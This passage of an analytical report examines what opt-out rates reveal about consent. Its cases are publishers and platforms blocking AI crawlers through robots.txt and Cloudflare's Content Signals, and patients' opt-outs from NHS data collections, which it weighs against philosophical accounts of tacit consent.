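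The same study also tested network blocking, where the reputable and misinformation sites differed less than in their robots.txt rules. When the researchers requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused. The misinformation sites almost never had a matching rule in robots.txt, so many of these refusals probably came from general protection against bots and had little to do with AI, though they still keep the text from the crawler.

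A few sites explicitly allow AI crawlers. By October 2024, Liu and colleagues had found 79 popular sites with a rule allowing GPTBot, including well-known right-wing misinformation sites and some online shops.

### Why publishers refuse

A robots.txt file doesn't record why a publisher blocks a crawler, so the evidence on motives comes from what publishers say and from what they do when their circumstances change. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who manages search traffic at the Telegraph, told BuzzStream that publishers block AI crawlers "because there's almost no value exchange". Search engines also copy articles, but they send back readers who see advertisements or subscribe. He said that chatbots send few readers and that AI companies are unwilling to pay for the articles they train on.

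Many publishers have stopped blocking AI crawlers once they were paid. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to companies that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast, Vox Media and Dotdash Meredith. This is the best evidence that much of the blocking was bargaining. But deals don't explain every removal. The British-based publisher Future removed GPTBot from the robots.txt files of more than ten of its sites in May 2024, and three months later its chief executive said it had no partnership with OpenAI.

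At the same January 2026 event, Katsur openly made the case for bargaining. He argued that no market for content can form while AI companies get it for free, and he urged publishers to "link arms" and block AI crawlers together, even if only for 72 hours. This would be a data strike as Vincent and colleagues define it. Katsur accepted that it might lead to an antitrust suit, which he called "a good problem to have" because it would mean the publishers were still in business.

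A publisher can block a company's crawler and still have a deal that lets the company use its work. The Associated Press has an agreement with OpenAI but blocked GPTBot in July 2026, and El País blocked Perplexity's crawler although its owner has a partnership with Perplexity. FT Strategies points out that a publisher may deliver licensed articles through a private feed and close its public site to all crawlers.

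Publishers also block AI crawlers for fear that readers who get the news from a chatbot will not visit their sites. This ought to make them most wary of crawlers that fetch pages for live answers, since a summary of this morning's report replaces it more directly than a model trained on last year's archive. Yet 23 of the 70 publishers in FT Strategies' sample barred GPTBot while giving OAI-SearchBot at least some access. OpenAI advises publishers to admit the search crawler if they want to appear in ChatGPT's summaries, and many apparently judge that being left out would be worse than being summarised. Others disagree, and BuzzStream put the share blocking live-answer crawlers at 71%.

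The startups that Mehri and colleagues studied have less reason than publishers to block AI crawlers, because their websites consist mostly of marketing and documentation that the companies want people and chatbots to find. Of the 569 robots.txt files, 467 named no AI crawler.

Google has leverage over publishers that other AI companies lack. All 70 publishers in FT Strategies' sample left at least part of their sites open to Googlebot, even though it also gathers content for AI Overviews. Clarkson-Bennett suspects publishers are "a little kinder" to Google because its other products bring them something in return. Some may also fear that blocking Google-Extended would hurt their search ranking, though Google says it doesn't. The lower blocking rates for Google-Extended are therefore poor evidence that publishers object less to Google's training than to OpenAI's.

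### What a refusal costs

Blocking AI crawlers may reduce a publisher's readership. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large news sites, about three quarters of which began blocking AI crawlers from mid-2023. They compared each site's weekly visits before and after it first blocked a crawler with visits to sites that had not yet done so or never did. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had in the weeks before the blocking. The main analysis stops in May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews and disrupted traffic for all sites.

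Visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a site blocked AI crawlers. Three sources of traffic data gave similar estimates, but only one was precise enough to rule out no effect; its range was a fall of 1% to 13%. The source that best excludes bots, a panel of US households, gave a range from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. After about 20 weeks, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a wider group of 500 news sites, visits fell by about 7% among the top 50 and half that among the next 50, while the rest saw no fall.

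The fall is hard to explain. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a publisher less often once it blocks AI crawlers, so fewer people think of visiting it. But they note that AI services sent publishers very little traffic before May 2024, and blocking a training crawler cannot remove old articles from a model that has already been trained. It would be surprising if fewer chatbot mentions reduced a large newspaper's visits by 7% within six weeks.

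The study ruled out some other explanations. Randomly chosen refusal dates produced no comparable fall, and 19 of the 24 sites that refused changed nothing else in robots.txt at the time. But a publisher could have tightened its paywall in the same month without changing that file. The study is evidence of a modest, probably temporary loss for the largest publishers, but not clear evidence of any loss for smaller ones.

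A refusal is stronger evidence of objection when the person or organisation refusing loses something by it. A patient who sets a national data opt-out still gets the same treatment, so even a mild dislike may be enough. A newspaper that loses visits by blocking crawlers also loses advertising income, so if it keeps blocking them, it must either object strongly or expect to gain more later. Publishers that blocked crawlers in 2023 could not have known how much traffic they would lose, though, because nobody had measured it, and most would have struggled to distinguish a 7% fall from the general decline in news traffic. Some stopped blocking in 2024. Zhao and Berman think that others may accept a short-term loss to improve their position in licensing talks. Such a refusal is an objection to the current terms.

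Some publishers also allow crawlers they would rather block, because blocking them would lose too much traffic. A publisher that depends on Google Search cannot realistically block Googlebot, even if it objects to AI Overviews. Allowing Googlebot in robots.txt therefore reflects the publisher's need for search traffic, not necessarily its approval of the summaries.

### Artists and robots.txt

Large publishers have staff who understand crawlers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 individual artists, recruited through professional networks and online groups, most of whom earned money from their art. They found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would be likely to use it, even though 77% did not trust AI companies to respect it. More than 97% of all the artists wanted a mechanism that would actually block crawlers.

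Of the 38 artists who had their own websites and already knew of robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over the file. Another five could edit it but also posted on other platforms, where their rules had no effect.

The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites listed by two American professional associations. More than three quarters ran on one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of Wix let owners edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offered a single switch for refusing AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned it on.

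That is far below the 75% who said they would use robots.txt, but the two figures come from different groups. The survey probably attracted artists with strong views, since 83% had already done something to protect their work from AI, and people often do less than they say they will. Still, a biased sample can't easily explain such a wide gap. Some of the Squarespace artists must have been indifferent, or happy for AI companies to use their work. Others may never have seen the switch, which is off by default.

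## Who sets the opt-out: platform defaults

Squarespace's option to block AI crawlers is off by default, and most artists on the platform left it off. Other platforms turn on the opt-out by default, and most of their customers keep that setting too. In the five countries that Lawenda surveyed, opt-outs that were on by default appeared on 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while those that owners had to switch on appeared on at most 2.1%. Software companies therefore decide many of the opt-outs on ordinary websites, and the site owners may not know about them.

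The best-known evidence on defaults comes from organ donation. In *Do defaults save lives?* (2003), which Lawenda cites, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared countries that ask people to sign up as donors with countries that treat them as willing unless they object. Far more people counted as willing in the second group, a gap that differences in public opinion are unlikely to explain. The effect could be stronger for websites, because many people have heard of organ donation, but a shopkeeper whose platform writes her robots.txt may not know the file exists.

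### How Lawenda traced each opt-out

Lawenda took the domains that Common Crawl recorded between July and September 2026 under the national endings of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. In October his crawler reached 3,445,751 of these sites and collected the files and page tags in which a site can refuse AI training. A site counted as opting out if, for example, its robots.txt barred a named AI crawler from the whole site. A rule against all crawlers didn't count, because it may have nothing to do with AI.

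Only 45,837 sites (1.3%) opted out. The rate was 0.70% in Germany, about 1% in Hungary, 2.08% in Poland, 2.94% in Slovakia and 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These rates are far below those for news publishers, mainly because most websites are small. In each country, sites on a list of the world's most popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest.

Lawenda then worked out who had probably written each refusal. He compared the files with the templates that platforms and hosting companies use, and checked the companies' documentation and archived files to see whether each template refused AI training by default or only after the site owner turned the refusal on. If a file matched no template but was identical on two or more sites, he assumed it came from a plugin or a copied list. He classed the rest as individual files.

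Fewer owners wrote their own refusals than that last group suggests, since 43% of the individual files looked machine-generated. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences such as blank lines and the site's own name, only 0.23% to 0.44% of sites had individual files, depending on the country. In the Czech Republic, at most about one opt-out in nine therefore came from a file made for a single site.

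### Defaults against switches

| Vendor | If the owner does nothing | Share of the vendor's sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, shops in Poland | AI crawlers are refused | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, shops in the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary | Search is allowed and AI training refused | 60.3%, 62.4% and 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | No refusal | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
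| Squarespace | No refusal | 0.19% |

Shoptet, a platform for online shops, falls well short of IdoSell's 95%. About 1% of its shops have a line that permits every use, which their owners almost certainly chose. More than a third have no line at all. Some owners may have cleared the setting, but so many are unlikely to have done so within weeks of its introduction, so the default probably never reached many of those shops.

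Squarespace site owners with a strong reason to refuse do so far more often than others. Liu and colleagues found the switch turned on at 17% of American artists' Squarespace sites, roughly 90 times the share that Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general, though the two studies cover different countries and years.

The Cloudflare figure is probably too low. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt blocks Common Crawl's crawler, so sites that use it tend to be missing from the lists Lawenda worked from. He also drew a random sample of Slovak domains. It included 47 sites with this file, and 46 of them were missing from his main list. Cloudflare serves about a fifth of the web. If it has the same share in Slovakia, those 47 sites would be about 3% of Cloudflare's customers in the sample. That is above Lawenda's 2.1% ceiling, but still a small fraction of the share that a default reaches.

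### Shoptet's change in August and September 2026

Platforms have different customers, so comparing them can't prove that the default caused the refusals. Merchants who dislike AI companies may prefer IdoSell, for example. A natural experiment avoids this problem because an event outside the researcher's control changes one thing while the people concerned stay the same. Shoptet provided something close to a natural experiment.

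Lawenda looked up 25 Shoptet shops in Common Crawl's archive. A line refusing AI training appeared on 23 of them between the captures of 7 to 18 August 2026 and those of 4 to 17 September. It is very unlikely that 23 shopkeepers independently made the same decision in the same few weeks. Shoptet's help pages describe the refusal as the default, and a trial shop that opened in November came with it already selected.

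The sample is small and has no comparison group, and Lawenda only suggests using such changes as natural experiments in future work. The sample is good evidence of who wrote the line but can't show how the shopkeepers felt about it or how many will change the setting once they notice.

Shoptet's template accounts for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 70% on the Slovak one. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%, and the Slovak rate 0.88% instead of 2.94%. If nearly all of Shoptet's opt-outs came with that update, Czech opt-outs more than quadrupled in about a month, while hardly any site owners did anything.

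The Czech opt-out rate is over five times the German rate, but much of the difference may reflect the platforms that sites use rather than greater wariness of AI training. When Lawenda used a statistical model to allow for each site's platform, the gap between the two countries shrank from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. The Slovak gap shrank almost as much. He identified the platforms from the same files that contain the refusals, so this association does not prove that platforms cause the gaps, but it agrees with the archived copies.

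### Sites that Common Crawl does not record

Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely enters its archive. Counting refusals only among archived sites therefore misses some of the owners who refused most effectively.

Slovakia publishes its full register of domains, so Lawenda could measure the error. He drew 10,000 names at random from the 493,505 on the register, and 7,787 led to working sites. Of these, 4.30% opted out, against 2.94% on the list from Common Crawl, so the list missed about a third of the country's opt-outs. Nearly all the gap came from sites that blocked Common Crawl's crawler. Opt-outs that didn't mention the crawler were about as common on the list as off it.

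The lists also overstate the share of refusals that come from defaults, as Lawenda notes. Shoptet's setting produces about three quarters of the opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists, but in the Slovak random sample, vendor defaults of all kinds made up only 30% of opt-outs and individual files made up 47%. Shoptet's line refuses training but lets crawlers in, so its shops stay in Common Crawl while many other sites that refuse drop out. The Czech share is probably inflated in the same way, but the Czech register is not public, so nobody can say by how much. Across Slovakia, Shoptet's default therefore probably accounts for no more than about 30% of opt-outs.

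The domain lists also limit the comparison between countries. Lawenda built the Polish list from more sources than the others, and on the part that matches them, Poland's rate falls from 2.08% to 1.32%. The lists cover only 13% of registered domains in Germany and 31% in Poland. Blocks that companies such as Cloudflare apply in their networks do not appear in the files Lawenda collected, so he probably underestimates how much intermediaries matter. He also formed his hypotheses after a first look at the data, so their agreement with the results is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

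### Cloudflare's settings

Cloudflare serves so much of the web that its choices can affect many more sites than a shop platform's. On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare (2025) announced that it was the first company of its kind to block AI crawlers "by default". But the announcement said Cloudflare would ask the owner of each new domain, at sign-up, whether to allow AI crawlers, which is a prompt rather than a default because the owner has to answer. More than a million existing customers had already chosen to block AI crawlers through a one-click option introduced the year before.

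Cloudflare launched its managed robots.txt on the same day. When an owner turns it on, Cloudflare places its own rules against AI training above the existing contents of the site's file, and Cloudflare (2025) promised to update them as new crawlers appear. Owners no longer have to name every crawler themselves, but Cloudflare decides which ones are listed.

In September 2025 Cloudflare added Content Signals, a line in robots.txt that states what a crawler may do with a page after fetching it. Allen, in *Giving users choice with Cloudflare’s new Content Signals Policy*, defines three uses that a site can answer with yes or no. The signal "search" covers ordinary search results, "ai-train" covers training, and "ai-input" covers feeding a page to a model so that it can answer a question. Leaving one out means that the site neither permits nor refuses that use. A site that wants to appear in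 search results but not in training data would have this line:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Cloudflare wrote this for the 3.8 million domains that had turned on its managed file. Allen says the company left out "ai-input" because it did not know those customers' preference, "and we don't want to guess". This was a careful approach to delegated consent, since Cloudflare passed on the owners' refusal of training without choosing for them on "ai-input".

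Cloudflare was less careful nine months later. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that the same customers' files would gain another preference, "use=reference", which allows a crawler to index a page, quote an excerpt and link back. Summarising the page requires a more permissive value, "full". A preference against summaries is very close to the one Allen had declined to guess, and the announcement doesn't mention asking the customers about it.

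It also contained a much riskier plan. Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's Applebot each collect pages for both search and training. From 15 September, Cloudflare would block all three for any customer who had chosen to block training, unless the customer objected beforehand. A site whose owner had turned on the one-click block in 2024 and forgotten about it could have disappeared from Google Search.

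Cloudflare dropped that plan. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company turned existing blocks into a new setting. The setting blocks crawlers used only for training and uses robots.txt to ask crawlers used for both search and training not to train on the pages they fetch for search. Site owners keep their place in search results but have to trust Google, Apple and Microsoft to respect the request, and Microsoft does not expect to support it until early 2027. Owners can still choose to block these mixed-use crawlers completely.

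Cloudflare's newest default depends on how a site earns money. In *Say it once*, Lee explains that a new customer can tick a box stating that the domain earns money from advertisements, and Cloudflare then sets training to refused. For everyone else it adds no blocks. This is sensible because a publisher loses advertising income when a chatbot replaces a visit, while a furniture shop may want its sofas in the chatbot's answer. But Cloudflare is inferring the owner's view on AI from an answer about advertising.

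Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, several times the share that Lawenda found using the managed file. Part of the difference is that Lawenda could not see blocks in Cloudflare's network. The question at sign-up may explain more of it, because people who would never look for the setting may still answer when asked. Data on how new customers answer would be the best test of this explanation, but Cloudflare does not appear to have published any.

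Keller (2026) points out in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that Cloudflare controls the vocabulary, enforces the refusals in its network and was testing a system for charging AI companies to crawl. Cloudflare may therefore gain commercially when sites refuse, since a crawler that gets in free has no reason to pay. Keller expected Content Signals to become a de facto standard because infrastructure companies can move faster than standards bodies. By October 2026, 81% of the opt-outs on Lawenda's Czech list used Content Signals, because Shoptet had adopted Cloudflare's wording.

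### Delegated consent

Lawenda calls this delegated consent and judges it against an informed choice by the person who holds the rights. By that standard, a refusal the rights holder didn't choose is defective. Such refusals aren't limited to websites. Shutterstock and ArtStation supplied artists' refusals in bulk, and a few GP practices in England seem to have opted out their patients.

The case for a protective default is that many people would refuse if it took no effort, as the artists' answers to Liu and colleagues suggest, and a default refuses for them straight away. Wrongly opting someone out is also easier to fix than wrongly including them. A shopkeeper who wants AI companies to have her pages can change the setting later, whereas an artist who finds the setting a year late can't easily get her pictures out of a model already trained on them.

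But the platforms that refuse by default in Lawenda's data mostly host shops, which have less to fear from AI training than artists do and more to gain from chatbots that know their products. Lawenda notes that one changed default can make thousands of small shops visible or invisible to AI assistants. IdoSell's default is therefore harder to defend than Shoptet's, because IdoSell refuses AI crawlers as a group, while Shoptet refuses only training, allows search and leaves AI answers unset. If a platform has to guess what its merchants want, a narrower refusal does less harm to those who would have disagreed.

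Defaults also affect owners who did choose. A Shoptet merchant who objects to AI training has the same line in her file as thousands of merchants who never opened the settings page, so a developer can't tell them apart. Lawenda cites research on earlier browser privacy signals, such as Do Not Track, which found that a signal works only if its recipients accept it as the user's own choice. AI companies could cite the prevalence of defaults to discount every refusal, including deliberate ones. Whether a platform's default legally counts as the owner's decision is an open question.

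A platform without a refusal in its template also decides for its customers, since their sites stay open to AI crawlers unless someone chooses otherwise. Most sites in Lawenda's data are open for this reason. This inherited openness is no better evidence of agreement than an inherited refusal is of objection.

Lawenda sets out three designs for platforms. They can refuse AI training by default and tell owners how to change the setting, ask every owner at sign-up, or set nothing. Asking at sign-up is the best of the three for finding out what owners want, provided neither answer is preselected. Refusing by default and disclosing it protects more people, but its value depends on owners reading the disclosure. No study has yet asked merchants on Shoptet or IdoSell whether they know what their shops are refusing.

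## What opt-out numbers can show about consent

Even if everyone who opted out meant it, the opt-out rate would not measure the share of people who object. At the end of June 2021, about 5% of patients in England had a national data opt-out. That rate is consistent with 6% of patients objecting to the reuse of their records, or with 40% objecting if many of them had not heard of the new GP data collection or never got as far as opting out.

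### From opt-outs to objections

To appear in the count, a person has to hear about the use of her data in time, object to it and complete the opt-out. Four quantities describe this:

- *o* is the share of people who opt out.
- *a* is the share who knew about the use in time.
- *d* is the share who would refuse if informed.
- *c* is the share of knowing objectors who complete the process.

Suppose that half of 1,000 people hear about a scheme, that 20% of people would refuse if they knew of it, and that half of the objectors who know complete the form. Then 500 people know, 100 of them object and 50 opt out. The opt-out rate is 5%, although 20% object. In general:

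*o* = *a* × *d* × *c*, so *d* = *o* / (*a* × *c*)

Neither *a* nor *c* can exceed 1, so *d* cannot be smaller than *o*. The opt-out rate is therefore a floor: at least that many people object. The formula gives these results for a rate of 5%:

| Knew in time (*a*) | Knowing objectors who finished (*c*) | Implied share who object (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 5.5% |
| 55% | 100% | 9% |
| 55% | 50% | 18% |
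| 25% | 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% | 80% |

In the top row, nearly everyone knows about the scheme and accepts it. In the bottom row, most people would refuse, but three quarters of them have never heard of it. An official who cites a 5% opt-out rate as proof of public support is assuming that the public is close to the top row.

### The 2021 GP collection

There is some evidence on *a* and *d* for the 2021 collection. Which?'s *NHS health data sharing* reports a survey of nearly 1,700 people in England in July 2021, in which 55% had heard of the scheme. Of those who had not, 40% said they would now want to opt out. Tech Monitor's *The miscommunication of GPDPR* gives the more exact figures of 1,681 adults and 39%. It also reports Which?'s estimate that the 45% who had not heard of the scheme represented 20 million people.

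With 55% for *a* and the end-of-June rate of 4.97% for *o*, the formula gives a *d* of 9% if every knowing objector opted out, and 18% if half did. The poll suggests that *d* was much higher, at 39%, if people who had heard of the scheme felt the same as those who had not. On that assumption, *c* is 0.0497 / (0.55 × 0.39), so about 23% of knowing objectors had opted out.

The alternative is that nearly all objectors who knew about the scheme opted out, and that only 9% of people who had heard of it objected, against 39% of those who hadn't. That is hard to believe when most of the coverage was critical. Even if it were true, objectors would make up about 23% of adults, more than four times the opt-out rate.

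The inputs are rough. Which? ran the poll after the original deadline of 23 June, and if only 40% of people had heard by that deadline, *c* rises to 32%. The opt-out rate includes children, whom the poll left out, and more than half of the people it counts had opted out before June. It also counts national opt-outs, although only a Type 1 opt-out would have kept a record out of the new database. But these corrections are too small to explain the gap between 5% and 23%.

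The 39% is the weakest input and is probably too high. Saying yes to a pollster takes no effort, and people had just learned of the scheme from the survey itself. NHS Digital complained that Which? had not told respondents about the safeguards, such as the removal of identifying details before data left the surgery. HTN (2021), a health technology news site, noted that Which? had not disclosed how it described the scheme.

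NHS Digital's 2022 *Public survey summary report* has similar results, though, from a nationally representative sample of 1,703 people. Sixty-two percent knew that they could opt out, and 37% said they had done so or were likely to. The registered opt-out rate was then 5.35%. Together, these figures give a completion rate of 23%, the same as the Which? poll. The exact match is luck, but the similarity suggests that Which?'s wording was not the main reason for the gap.

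The survey also found that 22% of people believed they had already opted out, and 26% did not know whether they had. Some of the 22% may have had a Type 1 opt-out. But in the full sample, which included some extra respondents who use the internet little or not at all, 9.24% said they had registered a national opt-out, well above the true rate. So some people think they have opted out when they haven't. They are missing from *o*, but it would be unfair to count them as having agreed.

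### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula assumes that people who had heard of the scheme would object as often as people who hadn't. Without that assumption, dividing by *a* and *c* gives only the share of objectors among people who knew about the scheme, and the share among everyone else remains unknown.

The formula could err in either direction. People who worry about privacy follow news about it, so those who know of a scheme probably object more than average, which would make the formula overstate *d*. In NHS Digital's survey, people who had opted out or were likely to were more aware of the collection than others. But the survey also identified a group, 18% of the sample, who were unsure whether they would opt out. They were more often Asian and less affluent, had few firm opinions, and were uncomfortable with many of the uses described to them. If people like them hear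 of schemes late, the formula understates *d*.

Learning about a scheme can also change a person's view of it, and the effect depends on who tells them. Half of Which?'s respondents had heard of the collection only through the news or social media. NHS Digital tested more favourable messages, and 53% of people found it reassuring that the data would be pseudonymised. The share who "would refuse if informed" therefore depends partly on what counts as informing people, so no survey, however good, could find a single fixed number.

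Completion may also vary between groups. NHS Digital concluded that men, adults under 35 and the most affluent were the most likely to opt out. But Tazare and colleagues found that in the registered figures for June 2021, women opted out more than men, and the deprivation of a practice's area made no clear difference. Either the people who intend to opt out differ from those who do, or the two sources count different kinds of people. Either way, it is risky to apply a survey's estimate of *c* to the whole population.

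Some objectors do not finish opting out because they think a refusal is pointless. Lawenda cites research finding that people's efforts to protect themselves online depended less on skills than on attitudes such as cynicism about privacy. Among the artists Liu and colleagues surveyed, a common reason for not wanting to use robots.txt was that it does not fully stop crawling.

That survey also provides a rough check of the formula, because it measured objection separately. Over 97% of the artists wanted a way to block AI crawlers, 41% had heard of robots.txt, and 11 of the 38 who knew of it and had their own websites had used it. Multiplying the three shares predicts an opt-out rate of about 12%. Liu and colleagues found that 17% of artists on Squarespace had turned on its block. The two rates are of the same order, although a switch is easier to use than a file and 38 is a small sample. So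 nearly all artists may object even when fewer than one in five opt out.

### Comparing two defaults

A different calculation avoids estimating awareness, but it needs data from both an opt-out rule and an opt-in rule. Let *o* again be the share who refuse under the opt-out rule, and let *i* be the share who agree under the opt-in rule. Both groups acted against the default, so their choices are evidence of what they want. The remaining people, a share of 1 − *o* − *i*, follow whichever default applies and reveal no preference.

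Goldin and Reck (2018) work out the theory behind this in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. In their invented example, 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when it has to ask, and 65% do when it can use the data unless they refuse. So *i* is 40%, *o* is 35%, and the remaining 25% follow the default. Among the 75% who would choose the same way under either rule, 53% prefer to share. Among all customers, anywhere from 40% to 65% could prefer to share, because the default followers could prefer either option.

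People who follow a default may not want the same things as everyone else. Goldin and Reck studied workers whose employer changed the default for joining its pension plan, and found that those who followed the default were more likely to want to join than those who didn't. Data sharing could easily differ from pensions, but there is no reason to expect the two groups to have the same preferences about it.

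Two other assumptions matter for data sharing. The people under each rule have to be comparable, ideally because defaults were assigned at random. The default also has to push everyone in the same direction. Goldin and Reck point out that this fails if some customers would share their data only when sharing is not the default. At least one commenter on care.data felt this way. A patient who would say yes if asked, but opts out because nobody asked, is counted in both *o* and *i*, so the calculation understates how many people follow the default.

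Platform settings show how large the silent group can be. IdoSell blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant allows them, and 4.8% of its shops lack the block, so *i* is at most about 5%. Squarespace allows them unless the owner opts out, and 0.19% of its sites have done so, so *o* is 0.2%. These figures imply that 95% of owners would keep either default. They also imply that almost all of those who chose favoured AI crawlers, but that conclusion is unsafe because the two platforms have different customers. IdoSell's are Polish shops, which want chatbots to find their products, while Squarespace hosts many kinds of site. If the 17% for Liu and colleagues' artists replaces the 0.19%, the silent group falls to 78%, and most of those who chose are against.

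A platform could get a much better answer by randomly assigning new customers to an opt-in or opt-out default. The NHS could not easily do this, and since it has never run an opt-in version of its collections, nobody knows what share of patients would opt in. In the 2021 figures, 5% of patients refused, and the other 95% are a mixture of patients who were willing and patients who just kept the default.

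### Refusals that nobody chose

Normally *o* is a lower bound on *d*, because every opt-out comes from a person who objects. Under delegated consent, a platform can write the refusal for its users, so *o* can be larger than *d*. If *o* were still a lower bound, IdoSell's figures would mean that at least 95% of its merchants object to AI crawlers, and there is no reason to believe that.

Opt-out counts show the minimum level of objection only if they exclude refusals that nobody chose. On the Czech list, Shoptet's template alone accounts for more than three quarters of all refusals. Lawenda recommends that authorities report vendor defaults separately from individual opt-outs.

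When the default is to refuse, the informative number is the share of owners who switched it off. Roughly 1% of Shoptet shops permit every use, and their owners almost certainly chose to, so at least that share of Shoptet's merchants accept AI training. The true share could be many times higher.

### When silence counts as consent

Both calculations leave a large group who did nothing. Political philosophers have long argued about when doing nothing amounts to agreement, because hardly anyone has ever expressly consented to their government. A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, starts with a board meeting. The chairman proposes to move next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks. Simmons holds that the members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye", because of the conditions in which they stayed silent.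 He lists five:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. She has a definite and reasonable period in which to object, and knows how to do it.
3. She knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences for her.

The first three conditions rule out silence that comes from a misunderstanding. The fourth would not be met if members could object only by turning a back handspring, nor the fifth if the chairman had objectors sacked and jailed. Ordinary awkwardness, such as nervousness about speaking to the chairman, doesn't violate these conditions. Simmons sets them because he thinks consent must be given knowingly and deliberately.

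In 2025 Meta announced that it would train AI on the public posts of adult users in Europe, and set 27 May as the last day to object. The Norwegian Consumer Council's *Letter to Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway* (2025) complained about the deadline, and also that only people with live Facebook accounts could opt out, which excluded anyone else whose data Meta had collected. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explained that an objection after the deadline would affect only future training.

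| Case | Aware that silence counted | Clear period | Known end | Easy means | No severe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| care.data, 2014 | Mostly not: 23% remembered the leaflet | Not fixed | No, the start date kept moving | Partly: through the GP practice, with no form supplied | Yes, though officials feared missed screening invitations |
| GP data collection, 2021 | About half, by July | Six weeks, later extended | Yes at first, then no date | Partly: a paper form for the opt-out that mattered | Yes |
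| Federated Data Platform, 2026 | Unknown | None | None | No opt-out, only an objection with reasons | Yes, though one surgery warned that care might suffer |
| Meta's AI training, 2025 | Most, in a German survey | Until 27 May | Yes | Only for account holders | Yes |
| Artists and Stable Diffusion 3 | Many were not | December 2022 to 3 March 2023 | Yes | Hard: one image at a time | Yes |
| Large publishers and AI crawlers | Yes, since 2023 | None, because crawlers keep returning | None | Yes | Modest for most crawlers, severe for Googlebot |
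| Owners of sites on hosted platforms | Unknown | None | None | Yes, if the platform has a switch | Yes, apart from lower visibility in chatbots |

No case meets all five conditions, but some failures matter more than others. In 2021 a patient who wanted to stop the collection had to print a form, fill it in and return it to her surgery, according to Full Fact's *What's happening with your NHS data?*. This was a nuisance, but closer to the case of the nervous board member than to that of the handspring. Lack of awareness was a much bigger failure. NHS For Sale, a campaign site, contrasts the leaflet that care.data sent to every household with the 2021 leaflets, which were only in surgeries when many people were staying away because of Covid. The deadline also mattered. medConfidential's *Collecting GP data* (2021) warned that a late opt-out would not remove records already taken, a rule that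 NHS Digital dropped in July.

Simmons's test applies to each person separately. A patient who read about the scheme in June 2021, understood the form and decided not to bother may well have consented, but her neighbour who had never heard of it did not. The 95% who did not opt out include both kinds of people, and the opt-out rate does not show how many there are of each.

Among the groups in the table, large publishers come closest to giving tacit consent when they don't block a crawler. They know what crawlers do, and a publisher that names twenty of them in robots.txt and omits another has probably thought about the choice. But AI companies never asked it about the years of articles they copied before publishing their crawlers' names. Allowing Googlebot fails the fifth condition, because a publisher that blocked it would lose its search traffic.

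Other philosophers require less for consent than Simmons does. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines it as the absence of active dissent. Both were writing about governments, but an NHS official could use either view to argue that 95% of patients had accepted the scheme. On Davis's view, however, the surveys rebut the presumption that silent patients agree, because in one poll 39% of those who had not heard of the scheme said they would refuse. Cíbik's definition better supports the official's argument, but it makes it easy to obtain consent from people who do not know there is anything to dissent from.

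### Low rates as acceptance

There is evidence besides people's silence for reading a low opt-out rate as acceptance. Since 2018, patients have been able to set a national opt-out online in a few minutes, at any time and without affecting their care. Most people knew by 2022 that they could opt out, and the rate has stayed close to 5.4% since late 2021, through years of news about NHS data. Someone with a strong objection would probably have acted by now. On this view, the 23% completion rate partly reflects how much people care, and many of the other 77% object too mildly to spend five minutes opting out.

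Other answers in NHS Digital's survey support this. A third of respondents had no concerns about the GP collection, 45% said they were unlikely to opt out, and 60% trusted the NHS with patient data. These answers are evidence of broad tolerance, but they come from asking people, and the opt-out rate adds little to that evidence. Someone with a mild objection, who would tick "no" on a form if given one, does not consent by failing to look for the form.

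A publicity campaign like the one ministers promised in 2021 would be a fair test of whether the low opt-out rate shows acceptance. If awareness rose from half of adults to nearly all and the rate hardly changed, that would be good evidence that it does. But the rate nearly doubled in the one month when awareness did rise quickly, which is evidence against acceptance.

### Surges as distrust of an actor

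Rates can also jump while the use of the data stays the same. The national opt-out covered research and planning in May 2021 and in June, and patients had not suddenly turned against epidemiology. What changed was the news about who would collect the records and who might get them. *Challenges in understanding inequities in help-seeking for possible cancer symptoms* links waves of NHS opt-outs to poorly run programmes that failed to earn trust, and names care.data, the 2021 collection and the Federated Data Platform. (It also describes all three as abandoned, which is wrong about the platform.)

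In surveys, people's willingness to share health data depends heavily on who receives it. In another Which? survey, on health apps, 53% of people said they would be comfortable sharing health data with public health bodies, and 31% with private companies developing health products. In NHS Digital's survey, 42% of those who said they had opted out gave the sale of data to a private company as a reason, close behind privacy (49%) and data security (48%). Many of these people would presumably let a university use their data for a cancer study, but their opt-out rules that out too.

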